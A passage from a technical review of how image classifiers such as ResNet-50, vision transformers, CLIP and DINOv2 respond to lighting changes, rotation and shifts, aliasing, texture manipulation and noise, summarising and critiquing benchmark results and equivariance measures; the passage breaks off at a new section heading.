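| Fine-tuning of ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|
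| Crops, flips and resizing | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| The same, plus simple colour changes | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| The same, plus AugMix and DeepAugment | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Crops, flips and resizing, with half the pictures replaced by real photographs | 51.8 | 55.8 |

AugMix and DeepAugment, two heavier methods of distorting training pictures, raise the score by almost 6 points on the digital test but lower it by about 1 on the physical one. A separate ResNet-50 trained with both methods scored 61.4% on the manual settings, against 50.2% for the plain version, but it was also trained on a much larger version of ImageNet, so the methods may not have caused the improvement.

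Im and colleagues took seven methods that adapt CLIP to each test picture using altered copies of it, and added copies with changed hue, saturation and brightness. On the automatic-exposure photographs of the screen, this made all seven methods less accurate, by 0.3 to 8.1 points. On the prints, accuracy changed by less than one point. So software brightness shifts are a poor substitute for real camera changes, and a good ImageNet-C brightness score is weak evidence that a classifier will handle a real change of exposure.

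### Why the answer changes

Most classifiers first subtract one number from every pixel value and divide the result by another. Both numbers come from the training set and are roughly 0.45 and 0.23 for ImageNet. Because they are the same for every picture, a brightness offset of 0.1 reaches the first layer as a shift of about 0.43. Edge detectors cancel this shift in the interior of the picture but not at the border, where CNNs usually pad with zeros and the offset creates a false edge.

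Dimming an image shrinks the edge detectors' responses everywhere, so the change reaches later layers. In a ResNet, the next step is batch normalisation, which subtracts a stored mean and divides by a stored spread. If both are 1, normalisation turns an edge response of 3 into 2. At 30% contrast, the response drops to 0.9, normalisation turns it into −0.1, and ReLU sets it to zero, which removes the edge from the feature map. If the network instead calculated the mean and spread from the dimmed image, both would shrink along with the response and the change would cancel.

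Researchers can test this explanation by re-estimating the statistics from the test pictures. Baek and colleagues did so on automatic-exposure photographs, using three existing methods. The first takes the statistics from the current batch of test pictures, the second gradually updates the stored statistics, and the third also adjusts the network to make its predictions more confident.

| ResNet-18 accuracy (%) | Stored statistics | Current batch | Gradual update | Confidence-based |
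|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 39.2 | 30.7 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| Prints | 13.1 | 15.8 | 20.0 | 16.0 |

Fresh batch-normalisation statistics made the screen results worse and helped a little on the prints, where accuracy stayed far below the 80.4% that ResNet-18 scores on the originals. None of the three methods improved EfficientNet-B0 on either dataset. In the ImageNet-C table, adding batch normalisation to VGG-19 didn't make it more sensitive to brightness or contrast relative to its error on clean images. Out-of-date statistics are therefore unlikely to be the main cause. The test isn't conclusive, because statistics computed over a batch may still fit any single picture badly.

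Layer normalisation does not make vision transformers robust to lighting changes, given how much accuracy SwinV2 and the CLIP vision transformer lose. It uses no stored statistics, and it would protect against dimming if each token contained only picture content. But the network adds a position encoding before normalising, and this encoding doesn't shrink when the picture loses contrast. Position therefore makes up a larger part of each token in a faint picture, and rescaling the whole token leaves that proportion unchanged. A brightness offset adds the same vector to every token, and layer normalisation removes only the part of that vector that is equal in all 768 numbers. These effects follow from the arithmetic, but none of these studies measured how many errors they cause.

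The evidence about the fixed numbers at the input is only indirect. Hendrycks and Dietterich fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on images after evening out their contrast region by region, which partly undoes the effect of lighting. The network's mean corruption error fell from 76.7 to 74.5, but that figure averages all 15 corruptions, so it doesn't show how much the error changed for lighting alone.

The camera can also destroy information. In an overexposed area, every pixel records the sensor's maximum value, so no classifier can recover the differences between them. In the dark, photons arrive at random and make the image noisy. A pixel that collects N photons on average fluctuates by about √N, which is 1% for 10,000 photons and 10% for 100. Raising the ISO amplifies the fluctuation along with the signal. Im and colleagues argue that adapting the network afterwards often can't make up for such losses.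 In their tests, CLIP's accuracy on the screen photographs rises from 49% to 82% when the camera setting suits the network, while the best method that works on the automatic-exposure photographs alone reaches 58%.

Lost information surely explains the drop in accuracy on the blackest and whitest photographs. It is a weaker explanation for the drop under automatic exposure, because Baek and colleagues describe those photographs as consistently good for human viewers, and if a person can name the object, the information is still in the file. Under three of the lighting conditions, they also found that an augmented ResNet-50 scored 64% to 67% on pictures so dark or bright that people struggle with them, but 20% to 49% on pictures that suit people. These judgements about human vision rest on inspecting examples. Until someone has people classify the same photographs, we can only guess how much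 of the loss comes from the sensor and how much from the network.

### Shadows, coloured light and spotlights

Nearly every change so far has applied one rule to the whole picture, but a shadow multiplies some pixels by a smaller factor than others. This creates an edge that isn't part of any object, and an edge detector responds to it as it would to an object's outline. Normalising the whole picture can't remove the shadow, because a single factor can't correct both the lit and shaded parts.

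Coloured light multiplies the red, green and blue values by different factors. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) tests correcting colour and contrast shifts in pictures before CLIP classifies them. Correction raised accuracy by 9.9% for colour shifts and 4.1% for contrast shifts, and by up to 15% and 12% respectively when the shifts were extreme. Part of the damage was therefore reversible, and colour shifts caused at least as much of this reversible damage as contrast shifts in the ranges tested. Training on random changes of hue and contrast also helps, but *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation* (2026) notes that the resulting models are still less robust to lighting than humans.

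A spotlight lights a scene unevenly and can also tint it and overexpose parts of it. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) found that directed, coloured spotlights sharply lower the success rate of robot-control models that rely on camera images.

There is little physical evidence on how lighting that casts shadows affects image classifiers. ImageNet-ES Diverse varies the direction of its lamps, but its subjects are flat prints, which cast no shadows on themselves. A robustness guarantee for shadows would also have to cover many more variations, because a shadow has a position, shape, darkness and softness, while a uniform brightness change has one parameter and coloured light has three, one per colour channel.

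## How much does rotating an image alter the classifier's answer?

Rotation, like a uniform brightness change, has only one parameter, but it lowers a classifier's accuracy much more. Rotating each ImageNet photograph by a random angle of up to 30 degrees lowers a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by 8 percentage points, and choosing the most damaging angle for each photograph lowers it by 31 points. Vision transformers lose accuracy too, and whether they lose more than CNNs depends on the measure.

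### Early tests on CNNs

The ResNet-50 figures come from *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017). They tried 31 angles and 25 shifts of up to 24 pixels on images 299 pixels wide. ResNet-50 classified 76.0% of the unaltered images correctly.

| ResNet-50 accuracy (%) | Random setting | Worst setting found |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation only | 67.9 | 45.0 |
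| Shift only | 73.2 | 60.4 |
| Both | 63.4 | 31.4 |

Classifiers get most images wrong at only a few settings, but they get a significant fraction wrong at a fifth of the settings or more. The angles that cause errors are scattered across the range. A network can misclassify an image at 8 degrees and classify it correctly at 12, so a correct answer at a large angle doesn't guarantee one at a smaller angle.

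Training a network to withstand small pixel changes didn't make it more robust to rotation. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, a network trained against worst-case pixel changes scored 21.0% at the worst angle, compared with 24.7% for an ordinary network. This is consistent with the fact that even a slight rotation changes an image's pixels by far more than such training covers.

Shifting an image by a single pixel can change the classifier's answer. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) tested six CNNs on 1,000 ImageNet pictures before and after moving or resizing each picture by one pixel. With ordinary crops, ResNet-50 changed its answer for 6% or 14% of the pictures, depending on which of two published versions they used. When they shrank the picture and placed it on a black background, the figures rose to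 20% and 29%. These results predate vision transformers, but *Lost in Translation* (2024) concludes that modern networks still handle small, realistic transformations poorly.

### Aliasing: fine detail becomes false coarse detail

Downsampling can make a CNN's output change when the image shifts, even though convolution is translation-equivariant. Without downsampling, averaging a shifted feature map over all positions should give the same number as before the shift. But suppose a filter responds only when an object part lies exactly at its centre. With a stride of two, the network detects the part at even positions and misses it at odd ones.

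The sampling theorem limits a row of N positions to N/2 light-dark cycles. If a layer contains more cycles than the next layer can represent, the excess appears as a coarser pattern that was never in the picture, which is called aliasing.

A picture 224 pixels wide might contain vertical stripes with 100 cycles across its width. Keeping every second pixel leaves 112 positions, which can represent at most 56 cycles. The remaining samples are identical to those of a pattern with 112 − 100 = 12 cycles, so later layers receive 12 broad stripes instead of 100 narrow ones.

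The false stripes also move the wrong way. Shifting the picture one pixel to the right should shift the feature map half a position to the right, but the false stripes shift about four positions to the left. That is almost half of their cycle, so light and dark nearly swap places.

Anti-aliased CNNs blur the feature map before downsampling, which removes detail too fine for the next layer. But the nonlinear steps can create new fine detail. ReLU cuts off the lower half of a wave and leaves sharp corners, which contain higher frequencies than the wave itself. On a map with 112 positions, a wave of 40 cycles acquires a component of 80 cycles, which appears as 32 cycles.

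Azulay and Weiss give a small example in which blurring before downsampling fails to keep the output the same when the image shifts. A single bright dot, blurred with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and then downsampled, gives the values 0, 4, 4, 0. If the dot starts one pixel further left, the values are 1, 6, 1, 0. Both rows add up to 8, so their averages over positions are equal. But if the next step sets every value below 5 to zero, the totals become 0 and 6.

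ReLU acts on each position separately, so by itself it causes no errors when the feature map shifts by whole positions, but the aliasing it introduces can affect the output when the shift is a fraction of a position. Rotation moves nearly every point by a fractional amount, and neighbouring regions by different amounts, so aliasing from both downsampling and nonlinear steps can affect the classifier's answer.

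Vision transformers also downsample. They turn patches into tokens with a convolution that moves 16 pixels at a time, which reduces a 224-pixel row to 14 positions in one step. Each resulting feature map can represent at most 7 cycles per row.

Two experiments by Azulay and Weiss support this explanation for CNNs. When they trained classifiers on the early layers of large networks, a one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5% of answers, and the share grew with depth as the downsampling accumulated. They also removed all downsampling from a small CNN, which made it exactly invariant to shifts without reducing its accuracy of about 80% on CIFAR-10. Doing the same for large images would require far more computation.

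Networks can still learn some invariance from their training pictures. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer for pictures that closely resembled the training set, but it did so nearly 30% of the time for the least typical pictures. Photographers tend to centre their subject and fill the frame with it, so a network can do well in training without learning to handle objects of other sizes or in other positions.

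### The Lie derivative

Counting changed answers doesn't show which part of a network causes them. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, instead measured how fast the output changes as a picture starts to turn. Let R_θ rotate a picture or a feature map by the angle θ. The Lie derivative of a function f at a picture x is

𝓛f(x) = d/dθ [ R₋θ f(R_θ x) ] at θ = 0

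Here R_θ rotates the input and R₋θ rotates the output back, so the Lie derivative is zero if f is equivariant. Class scores have no orientation, so they don't need to be rotated back. The Lie derivative of a whole classifier is therefore the rate at which its scores change with the rotation angle.

For each degree of rotation, the classifier's output changes by at most the Jacobian norm times the distance the image moves in pixel space. The actual change may be much smaller, because rotation moves the image in one particular direction, which may not be the one the network is most sensitive to.

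The local equivariance error (LEE) condenses the result into one number:

LEE(f) = average over pictures of ‖𝓛f(x)‖² / number of outputs

The Lie derivative also obeys a chain rule, which allows a breakdown by layer. If a network applies h and then f,

𝓛(f∘h)(x) = (𝓛f)(h(x)) + J_f · (𝓛h)(x)

where J_f is the Jacobian of f at h(x). The total is f's own error plus h's error after f has stretched or shrunk it. For a network with N layers, this becomes

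𝓛(network) = Σᵢ J₍after i₎ · 𝓛fᵢ

with J₍after i₎ the Jacobian of everything that follows layer i. A layer therefore contributes a lot if it violates equivariance badly, or if later layers amplify a small violation. The contributions are vectors that can partly cancel, so their lengths may add up to more than the length of the total.

Gruver and colleagues applied the breakdown to shifts and found that much of the error in CNNs came from downsampling and nonlinear steps. In vision transformers, the patch embedding contributed most, and layer normalisation, attention and the small per-token networks contributed about equally to the rest. For ResNet-50, the breakdown was almost the same for rotation and scaling as for shifts. This suggests aliasing is a common cause, because a network built for shifts would otherwise handle shifts differently from rotations.

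### Average sensitivity across 410 networks

They then measured equivariance error in 410 trained classifiers, including CNNs, vision transformers and networks that mix patches without attention. For shifts, rotation and shearing, more accurate networks had lower error. Trained vision transformers were often more equivariant than CNNs, although nothing in their design favours equivariance. This largely reflects their higher accuracy, since the two families did not differ significantly at equal accuracy.

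Larger networks, more data and better training recipes each reduced the error for shifts, often by more than adding an anti-aliasing blur to ResNet-50 did. But networks were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and less still on medical images. The gap was similar for CNNs and transformers.

One weakness of LEE is that it depends on the network's confidence, because Gruver and colleagues computed it from softmax probabilities. When a class has a probability of 50%, a small change in its logit changes the probability by a quarter as much. At 98%, the probability changes by only about 0.02 times as much as the logit. A more confident network can therefore have a lower LEE even if rotation moves its logits just as far. For shifts, Gruver and colleagues also counted how often the top label changed when they moved an image by 10 pixels. This count doesn't depend on confidence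 in the same way but showed a similar trend, so confidence alone is unlikely to explain the link between LEE and accuracy.

A vision transformer can learn to classify rotated images well when its training data contain every angle. Gruver and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained one on handwritten digits rotated by up to 180 degrees in either direction. Its error was 1.14%, compared with 0.68% to 2.28% for six networks designed for rotation. Most ordinary photographs are upright, so they don't provide this range of angles.

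### Worst-case accuracy of 18 networks

Wang and colleagues used GeoRobust to search for the most damaging combination of a rotation within 20 degrees, a shift of up to 22.4 pixels in each direction and a scale change of up to 10%. The program divides the range of settings into boxes, tests the centre of each and subdivides the most promising ones. It averaged between 800 and 1,700 tests per picture. It also computes lower "verified" accuracies, which depend on an estimated slope.

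BEiT in the table is a vision transformer that learns to predict hidden image patches before it learns to classify. Swin, XCiT and PiT are also transformers, while gMLP and Mixer combine information across patches without attention.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy at worst setting found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CNNs** | | | |
| Inception v3 | 24 | 73.6 | 28.2 |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 24 | 75.0 | 30.6 |
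| Inception v4 | 43 | 78.4 | 40.2 |
| ResNet-34 | 22 | 64.4 | 10.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 78.4 | 54.0 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 69 | 81.6 | 49.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 45 | 80.0 | 54.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 60 | 79.4 | 53.8 |
| **Transformers** | | | |
| ViT-B/32 | 88 | 75.6 | 23.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 | 81.4 | 41.2 |
| ViT-L/16 | 300 | 83.4 | 49.2 |
| BEiT, base | 65 | 83.8 | 56.4 |
| BEiT, large | 230 | 85.6 | 65.6 |
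| Swin | 88 | 80.2 | 34.6 |
| XCiT | 84 | 76.8 | 40.4 |
| PiT | 74 | 79.4 | 36.6 |
| **Neither** | | | |
| gMLP | 19 | 78.0 | 40.8 |
| Mixer | 60 | 72.2 | 27.2 |

Rotation accounts for only part of these losses. Wang and colleagues also ran a plain grid search on a ResNet-50 with a clean accuracy of 74%. Rotation alone lowered accuracy to 58%, scaling or shifting alone lowered it to 59%, and all three together lowered it to 46%.

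The results across all 18 networks only weakly support their conclusion that networks with more weights are more robust. The rank correlation between size and worst-case accuracy is only 0.23, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Without the two largest networks, it drops to 0.05. Clean accuracy predicts worst-case accuracy much better, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

Within model families, the effect of size is mixed. The large ViT and the large BEiT beat their base versions by 8 and 9 points at the worst setting but by only 2 points on clean pictures, so size may well help in those families. Among ResNets, going from 50 to 152 layers more than doubles the number of weights but doesn't change the score. ResNet-34 has nearly as many weights as ResNet-50 but scores 43 points lower, a gap that size can't explain. Different training recipes may be responsible, because the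 two also differ by 14 points on clean pictures.

Wang and colleagues also suggest that adding layers helps more than widening them. The "verified" figures support this, but at the worst settings found, the deeper ResNets are no better than ResNet-50. The wide ResNet-50 is 5 points worse than the ordinary one, but it is the only wide network in the test. Nearly all the accuracies are multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests that the test used about 500 pictures, so gaps of a few points could be due to chance.

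Patch size may matter more. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 have almost the same number of weights, but the version with 32-pixel patches scores 18 points lower at the worst setting. The aliasing explanation would predict this gap, because larger patches sample the image more coarsely. But larger patches also lower clean accuracy by 6 points, so aliasing may not be the whole reason.

### Why the two measures can disagree

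Gruver and colleagues found no significant difference between CNNs and transformers of equal accuracy, but the worst-case table contains some large differences. ResNet-152 and PiT both score 79.4% on clean pictures, but 53.8% and 36.6% respectively at the worst setting. ResNet-101 likewise leads Swin by 20 points. Architecture may not be the only reason, since Inception v4 and ResNet-50 are both CNNs with a clean accuracy of 78.4%, yet they differ by 14 points at the worst setting.

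A Lie derivative measures how the output changes at the very start of a rotation, while a worst-case test covers the whole range of angles. Suppose one network's margin follows 4 + 0.5·sin(20θ), with θ in degrees and the sine taken in radians. Its initial slope is 10 per degree, but the margin never falls below 3.5, so the answer never changes. Another network's margin follows 4 − 0.2θ − 0.02θ². Its initial slope is one-fiftieth as steep, yet its answer is wrong at 12 degrees. The second network would score better on LEE, and the first would score better on a worst-case test.

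In real networks, the slope of the loss at one angle is a poor guide to what happens several degrees away. Engstrom and colleagues followed the slope of ResNet-50's training loss for 200 steps to find rotations and shifts that cause errors, and this lowered accuracy only to 63.1%. Taking the worst of ten random settings lowered it to 47.8%, and taking the worst across the full grid lowered it to 31.4%.

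The two measures also average differently. LEE squares each picture's slope, so a few very sensitive pictures can dominate it, whereas accuracy counts each picture equally. The studies also prepared their pictures differently. Gruver and colleagues filled the empty corners with a reflection of the picture and changed one thing at a time, while GeoRobust's formula leaves the corners black and combines three changes. Neither study compares the two measures for rotation on the same networks, so how much each difference contributes is unknown.

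Average and worst-case accuracy also differ after training on rotated and shifted images. When Engstrom and colleagues added random rotations and shifts to ResNet-50's training, its accuracy at random angles reached 69.3%, above its 66.0% accuracy on unaltered images after the same training. Accuracy at the worst angle rose only from 45.0% to 47.3%. Training on the worst of ten random combinations of rotation and shift for each image raised it to 61.1%.

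### Black corners and interpolation

Part of the loss could come from how software rotates a picture. Unlike tilting a camera, turning a square picture inside a square frame leaves empty corners, which make up 12% of the frame at 20 degrees and 15% at 30 degrees.

To test whether cropping causes the drop in accuracy, Engstrom and colleagues trained and tested a ResNet-50 on images with a black margin wide enough that rotation cut nothing off. Accuracy at the worst angle was 23.8%, lower than the 45.0% without a margin, so missing content is not the main cause. The test doesn't rule out an effect from the corners, because the boundary between image and margin still tilts, and a network may respond to that edge.

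Rotating or shifting a picture leaves gaps at its edges, which can be filled with black or with a mirror image of the picture. On CIFAR-10, random rotations and shifts lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 60.8% with black filling and to 66.4% with mirrored filling, so the black areas explain perhaps 6 of the 32 points lost on average. With the worst rotations and shifts, accuracy was 8.1% with black filling and 5.4% with mirrored filling. Networks also adapt to the filling they train on. One that trained on rotated pictures with black gaps scored 60% at the worst black-filled setting but 41% when the gaps contained mirrored content.

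A quarter turn moves every pixel to another grid position, so it needs no interpolation and leaves no corners to fill. *What DINO saw* (2026) tests such turns on DINOv2. A linear layer uses the network's features to label each region of a picture, and the score is the average overlap between the predicted and true regions. The score dropped from 0.762 for upright pictures to 0.456 after a quarter turn, even though the researchers turned the features back before labelling. DINOv2 is therefore sensitive to orientation itself. Quarter turns can't show how much blurring and filled corners add to the effect at 10 or 20 degrees.

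### Position encodings under rotation

Rotation moves an object's parts to new places in the patch grid. At 20 degrees, the middle of a side moves by about 2.4 patches, so the network combines its content with a different position encoding. That makes the encodings an obvious suspect, but they explain little of DINOv2's loss. The same experiment included a version without any position encoding:

| Overlap score | Upright | Quarter turn | Sideways shift with wraparound |
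|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DINOv2 | 0.762 | 0.456 | 0.760 |
| No position encoding | 0.757 | 0.436 | 0.757 |
| ALiBi | 0.769 | 0.445 | 0.769 |

ALiBi adjusts attention according to the distance between patches. All three versions lose about 0.3 when the image is rotated by 90 degrees. Attention ignores order, so in the version without position encodings, moving whole patches around can't change what the model computes for each patch. That version's loss must come from the rotation of the content within each patch. The patch embedding has no built-in way to recognise a horizontal edge as a rotated vertical one.

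Classifiers use position. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) finds separate row and column features in four networks with absolute encodings like the original ViT's. Moving these features between patches lowered ImageNet accuracy more than comparable control changes did. The paper reports a similar separation for rotary encodings, which rotate the query and key vectors by an amount that depends on position. Rotating the image mixes rows with columns, so neither kind of encoding changes in a simple way. These experiments altered the encodings, not the images, so they don't measure how much a 10-degree rotation lowers accuracy.

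In *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations*, Santomauro, Portinale and Leonardi (2026) tested a positional encoding computed from the similarity between tokens. They trained networks on upright arrows, shapes, digits and small pictures of clothing, then rotated the test pictures. The similarity-based encoding gave higher accuracy than a learned absolute encoding on all four datasets, mainly at small and moderate angles. Because these pictures are simple, it is unclear whether the advantage extends to photographs.

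They also prove a Lipschitz bound for the encoding. If X contains N tokens and R is a rotation, then

‖simPE(RX) − simPE(X)‖ ≤ 2 · L_Φ · L_κ · √N · ‖RX − X‖

where L_κ is the Lipschitz constant of the similarity function and L_Φ that of the processing after it. The proof assumes that the tokens have limited length and that any vector the encoding normalises stays away from zero.

The bound doesn't explain the measured advantage. In the proof, R rotates each token's feature vector, not the picture before the network cuts it into patches. A learned absolute encoding depends only on grid position, so it doesn't change when the picture turns. That makes it perfectly stable by the bound's measure, yet it did worse in the experiments. The bound limits how much the encoding changes, but the classifier's answer also depends on how well the encoding still matches the content.

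### CLIP, DINOv2 and other recent encoders

In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) compared the image encoders of CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP (a relative of CLIP) and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL. They rotated images of written characters and computed the cosine similarity between the features before and after, which is 1 when two feature vectors point the same way. Similarity stayed high up to about 30 degrees and fell at larger angles. It fell the most for DINOv2, especially on printed letters, and less for SigLIP and Qwen2.5-VL. The characters were black on a plain white background, so filling the corners left empty by rotation didn't affect the results.

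DINOv2 was the most accurate network in the camera-exposure tests, so steadiness under one perturbation doesn't necessarily carry over to another. A drop in similarity also doesn't show how many answers a classifier would get wrong, because a classifier trained on DINOv2 could ignore the features that change with the angle, and one trained on CLIP could depend on a feature that changes only a little. For some of the less familiar scripts, similarity rose again at larger angles.

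Full vision-language models also recognise a rotated picture more easily when its content is familiar. Qiu and colleagues showed them pairs of images and asked whether rotating one could produce the other. For turns of 90, 180 and 270 degrees, GPT-5.2 recognised 99% of the matching photograph pairs and 85% of the matching sketch pairs. The open model Qwen3-VL-30B recognised 29% and 6%. The task requires more than a stable class label, because the model also has to work out how the two images relate.

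## How much do texture changes and noise alter the classifier's answer?

An object's surface texture can help a classifier identify it, while added noise only obscures the object. Filtering out about half of the measured texture reduces a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by a fifth, and strong Gaussian noise lowers the accuracy of most base-size vision transformers by 10 to 20 percentage points. The two effects need separate tests because a network could depend on textures such as fur or brickwork and still be unaffected by random speckle.

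### A cat with an elephant's skin

The best-known test of texture reliance comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer to make "cue-conflict" images, which combine the shape of one category with the texture of another. One image shows a cat with elephant skin. A standard ResNet-50 labelled it an Indian elephant and gave that label a probability of 64%.

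The test used 1,280 images in 16 categories, each combining the shape of an object with the texture of a different category. The images were made from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, and all four CNNs tested had classified these photographs correctly. Ten people also classified the combined images, seeing each for a fraction of a second. The score is the share of answers that matched the shape, excluding answers that matched neither shape nor texture. People scored 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

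CNNs' preference for texture over shape seems to come more from the training pictures than from convolution. Geirhos and colleagues tested a modified ResNet-50 whose features each cover at most 9 × 9 pixels, too few to contain an outline. It still put the correct ImageNet class among its top five for 70.0% of pictures, so a network trained on ImageNet has little need to learn shapes. They then gave every training picture the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer helped identify the class. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape in 81% of conflicts between shape and texture.

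### Three objections and a different test

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the cue-conflict images:

- The transferred "texture" also carries colour and pieces of outline, so a texture answer may have another cause.
- Style transfer covers the background as well as the object, which gives the texture category more of the picture than the shape category.
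- People answered by clicking on icons that resembled silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

They also argue that a conflict test shows which cue a network follows when two cues point to different classes, and that this can differ from the cue it needs in an ordinary photograph. Their test removes one cue at a time. They used a bilateral filter to smooth fine detail while mostly preserving strong edges. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using 3 × 3 for global shape and 6 × 6 for local shape. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 pictures in 16 categories. The table gives the accuracy of each on the altered pictures as a percentage of its accuracy on the originals.

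| | Texture filtered | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 89.2 | 87.0 | 24.0 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (CNN) | 92.5 | 94.9 | 64.7 |
| ViT | 92.1 | 93.0 | 63.6 |
| Swin (transformer) | 90.6 | 92.4 | 71.3 |
| CLIP ViT | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 |

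The basic ResNet-50 loses almost three quarters of its accuracy under the 6 × 6 shuffle, even though the pieces are about 37 pixels wide and keep their texture. A network that recognised objects by texture alone would hardly be affected. The 28% figure counts an answer only if the category's probability exceeded 50%, and it rises to 36% if the most probable category always counts.

The two ResNet-50 rows differ only in training, and that difference more than doubles the accuracy kept under the local shuffle. The ViT does no better on that test than ConvNeXtV2, so whether a network is a CNN or a transformer explains little of the variation.

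The columns are harder to compare with each other. Burgert and colleagues found that the filter leaves about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle leaves about 18% of the shape. The shuffle also creates false edges where the pieces meet. A bigger loss from shuffling could therefore mean that the network depends more on shape, or that the shuffle does more damage.

The network may also look more robust than it is, because Burgert and colleagues mostly chose pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. On the full ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, the network kept an average of 62% of its accuracy with texture filtered and 24% with local shape disrupted. Texture matters more there, presumably because many of the classes are breeds and species that share an outline. Even so, disrupting local shape reduced accuracy more than filtering texture did for 88% of the classes.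 Corn, guacamole and stone walls were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape. ResNet-50s trained on aerial photographs, where fields and housing look like repeating patterns, depended heavily on texture.

### Matching the damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, reply that the two kinds of suppression should be compared only when they destroy similar amounts of information about the category. They describe each picture by a fixed set of wavelet measurements, which record detail at several scales and places. They then find the directions that best separate the 16 categories in clean pictures and compute

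J = (spread between category averages) / (spread within categories)

The damage from a change is 1 − J(changed) / J(clean). If J falls from 4 to 3, for example, the damage is 0.25. Gaussian blur suppressed texture, and a grid distortion, which bends the picture smoothly instead of cutting it up, suppressed shape. At equal damage, all five CNNs lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion, which suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape.

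This reverses Burgert and colleagues' conclusion, but matching the damage may not be the reason, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced the shuffle with a gentler distortion. Before any matching, with blur and distortion each at one fixed setting, four of the five CNNs already lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion. ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion. Blur also softens outlines, and in their measurements it reduced one of the two shape scores to 57% of its original value, so some of the loss they attribute to texture may come from shape.

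Another weakness is that Jiang and colleagues fitted the damage scale to 800 clean pictures using up to 512 dimensions, which is enough to separate the categories partly by chance features of those pictures. A change could then lower J without removing much that a classifier or a person would use. Three other measures of separation gave broadly similar trends, but they don't rule this out if they use the same fitted space.

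### What is left of the texture-bias claim

Many cue-conflict images are also hard to interpret. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shapes or textures in them. Agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When ImageNet-trained CNNs could choose from all labels instead of a short list, they named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, so most answers matched neither. Geirhos and colleagues themselves noted that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

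A ratio of correct answers also does not show how well a network recognises either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues point out that 8% correct on shape and 2% on texture gives the same ratio as 80% and 20%. Their replacement benchmark uses clean shape and texture pictures from 20 categories, half of them recognisable mainly by shape and half by texture. Each picture scores 1 if the network ranks the correct label first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on. The texture preference is the average texture score divided by the sum of the average shape and texture scores. For ResNet-50 it is 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

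That near-even split partly reflects the choice of categories. Because each cue appears in its clean form, the split also doesn't show which cue the network would follow in a fair conflict. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network can barely use shape.

When style transfer gives an image the shape of one object and the texture of another, ImageNet-trained CNNs classify it by texture far more often than people do. The evidence does not support the broader claim that CNNs recognise ordinary objects mainly by texture. The basic ResNet-50 depends on details a few dozen pixels across, and the shuffle and blur experiments give conflicting evidence on whether those details are shape or texture. Retraining the same architecture changes the result so much that neither experiment is evidence of a fixed property of convolution.

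### Noise and spatial frequency

Noise hides fine detail first, so a network that relies on texture might cope badly with it. Geirhos and colleagues found some support for this on ImageNet-C. Adding the painted pictures to ResNet-50's normal training strongly improved its results on 13 of the 15 corruption types, including all three kinds of noise, and lowered its mean corruption error from 76.7 to 69.3. Brightness was one of the two exceptions. However, Burgert and colleagues cite evidence that painted training pictures may improve robustness whether or not the network comes to prefer shape.

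Those results predate vision transformers. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2025) reports that transformers often lost less accuracy than CNNs in later tests on ImageNet-C, although many of these comparisons also varied the training recipe.

A common explanation of the difference is based on spatial frequency. Gaussian noise has equal energy at all frequencies, whereas photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so noise overwhelms the high frequencies first. Convolution filters that subtract neighbouring pixels amplify this noise, while the weighted averages in self-attention reduce it. For example, an equal average over 16 tokens reduces the standard deviation of independent noise to a quarter. Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, describe self-attention as a low-pass filter, which keeps low frequencies, and convolution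 as a high-pass filter.

Jiang and colleagues' blur results fit this explanation. At one strength of blur, which removes high frequencies, five transformers kept 84% of their accuracy on average and five CNNs kept 68%. Networks that rely less on fine detail should also lose less accuracy when noise covers it. But the explanation is incomplete, because the shortcut around each attention step passes on the token without averaging, noise can alter the attention weights themselves, and the patch embedding is a convolution whose filters can also subtract. The five transformers also had different training recipes, some of them much heavier than a standard CNN's.

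### Patterned noise and damaged patches

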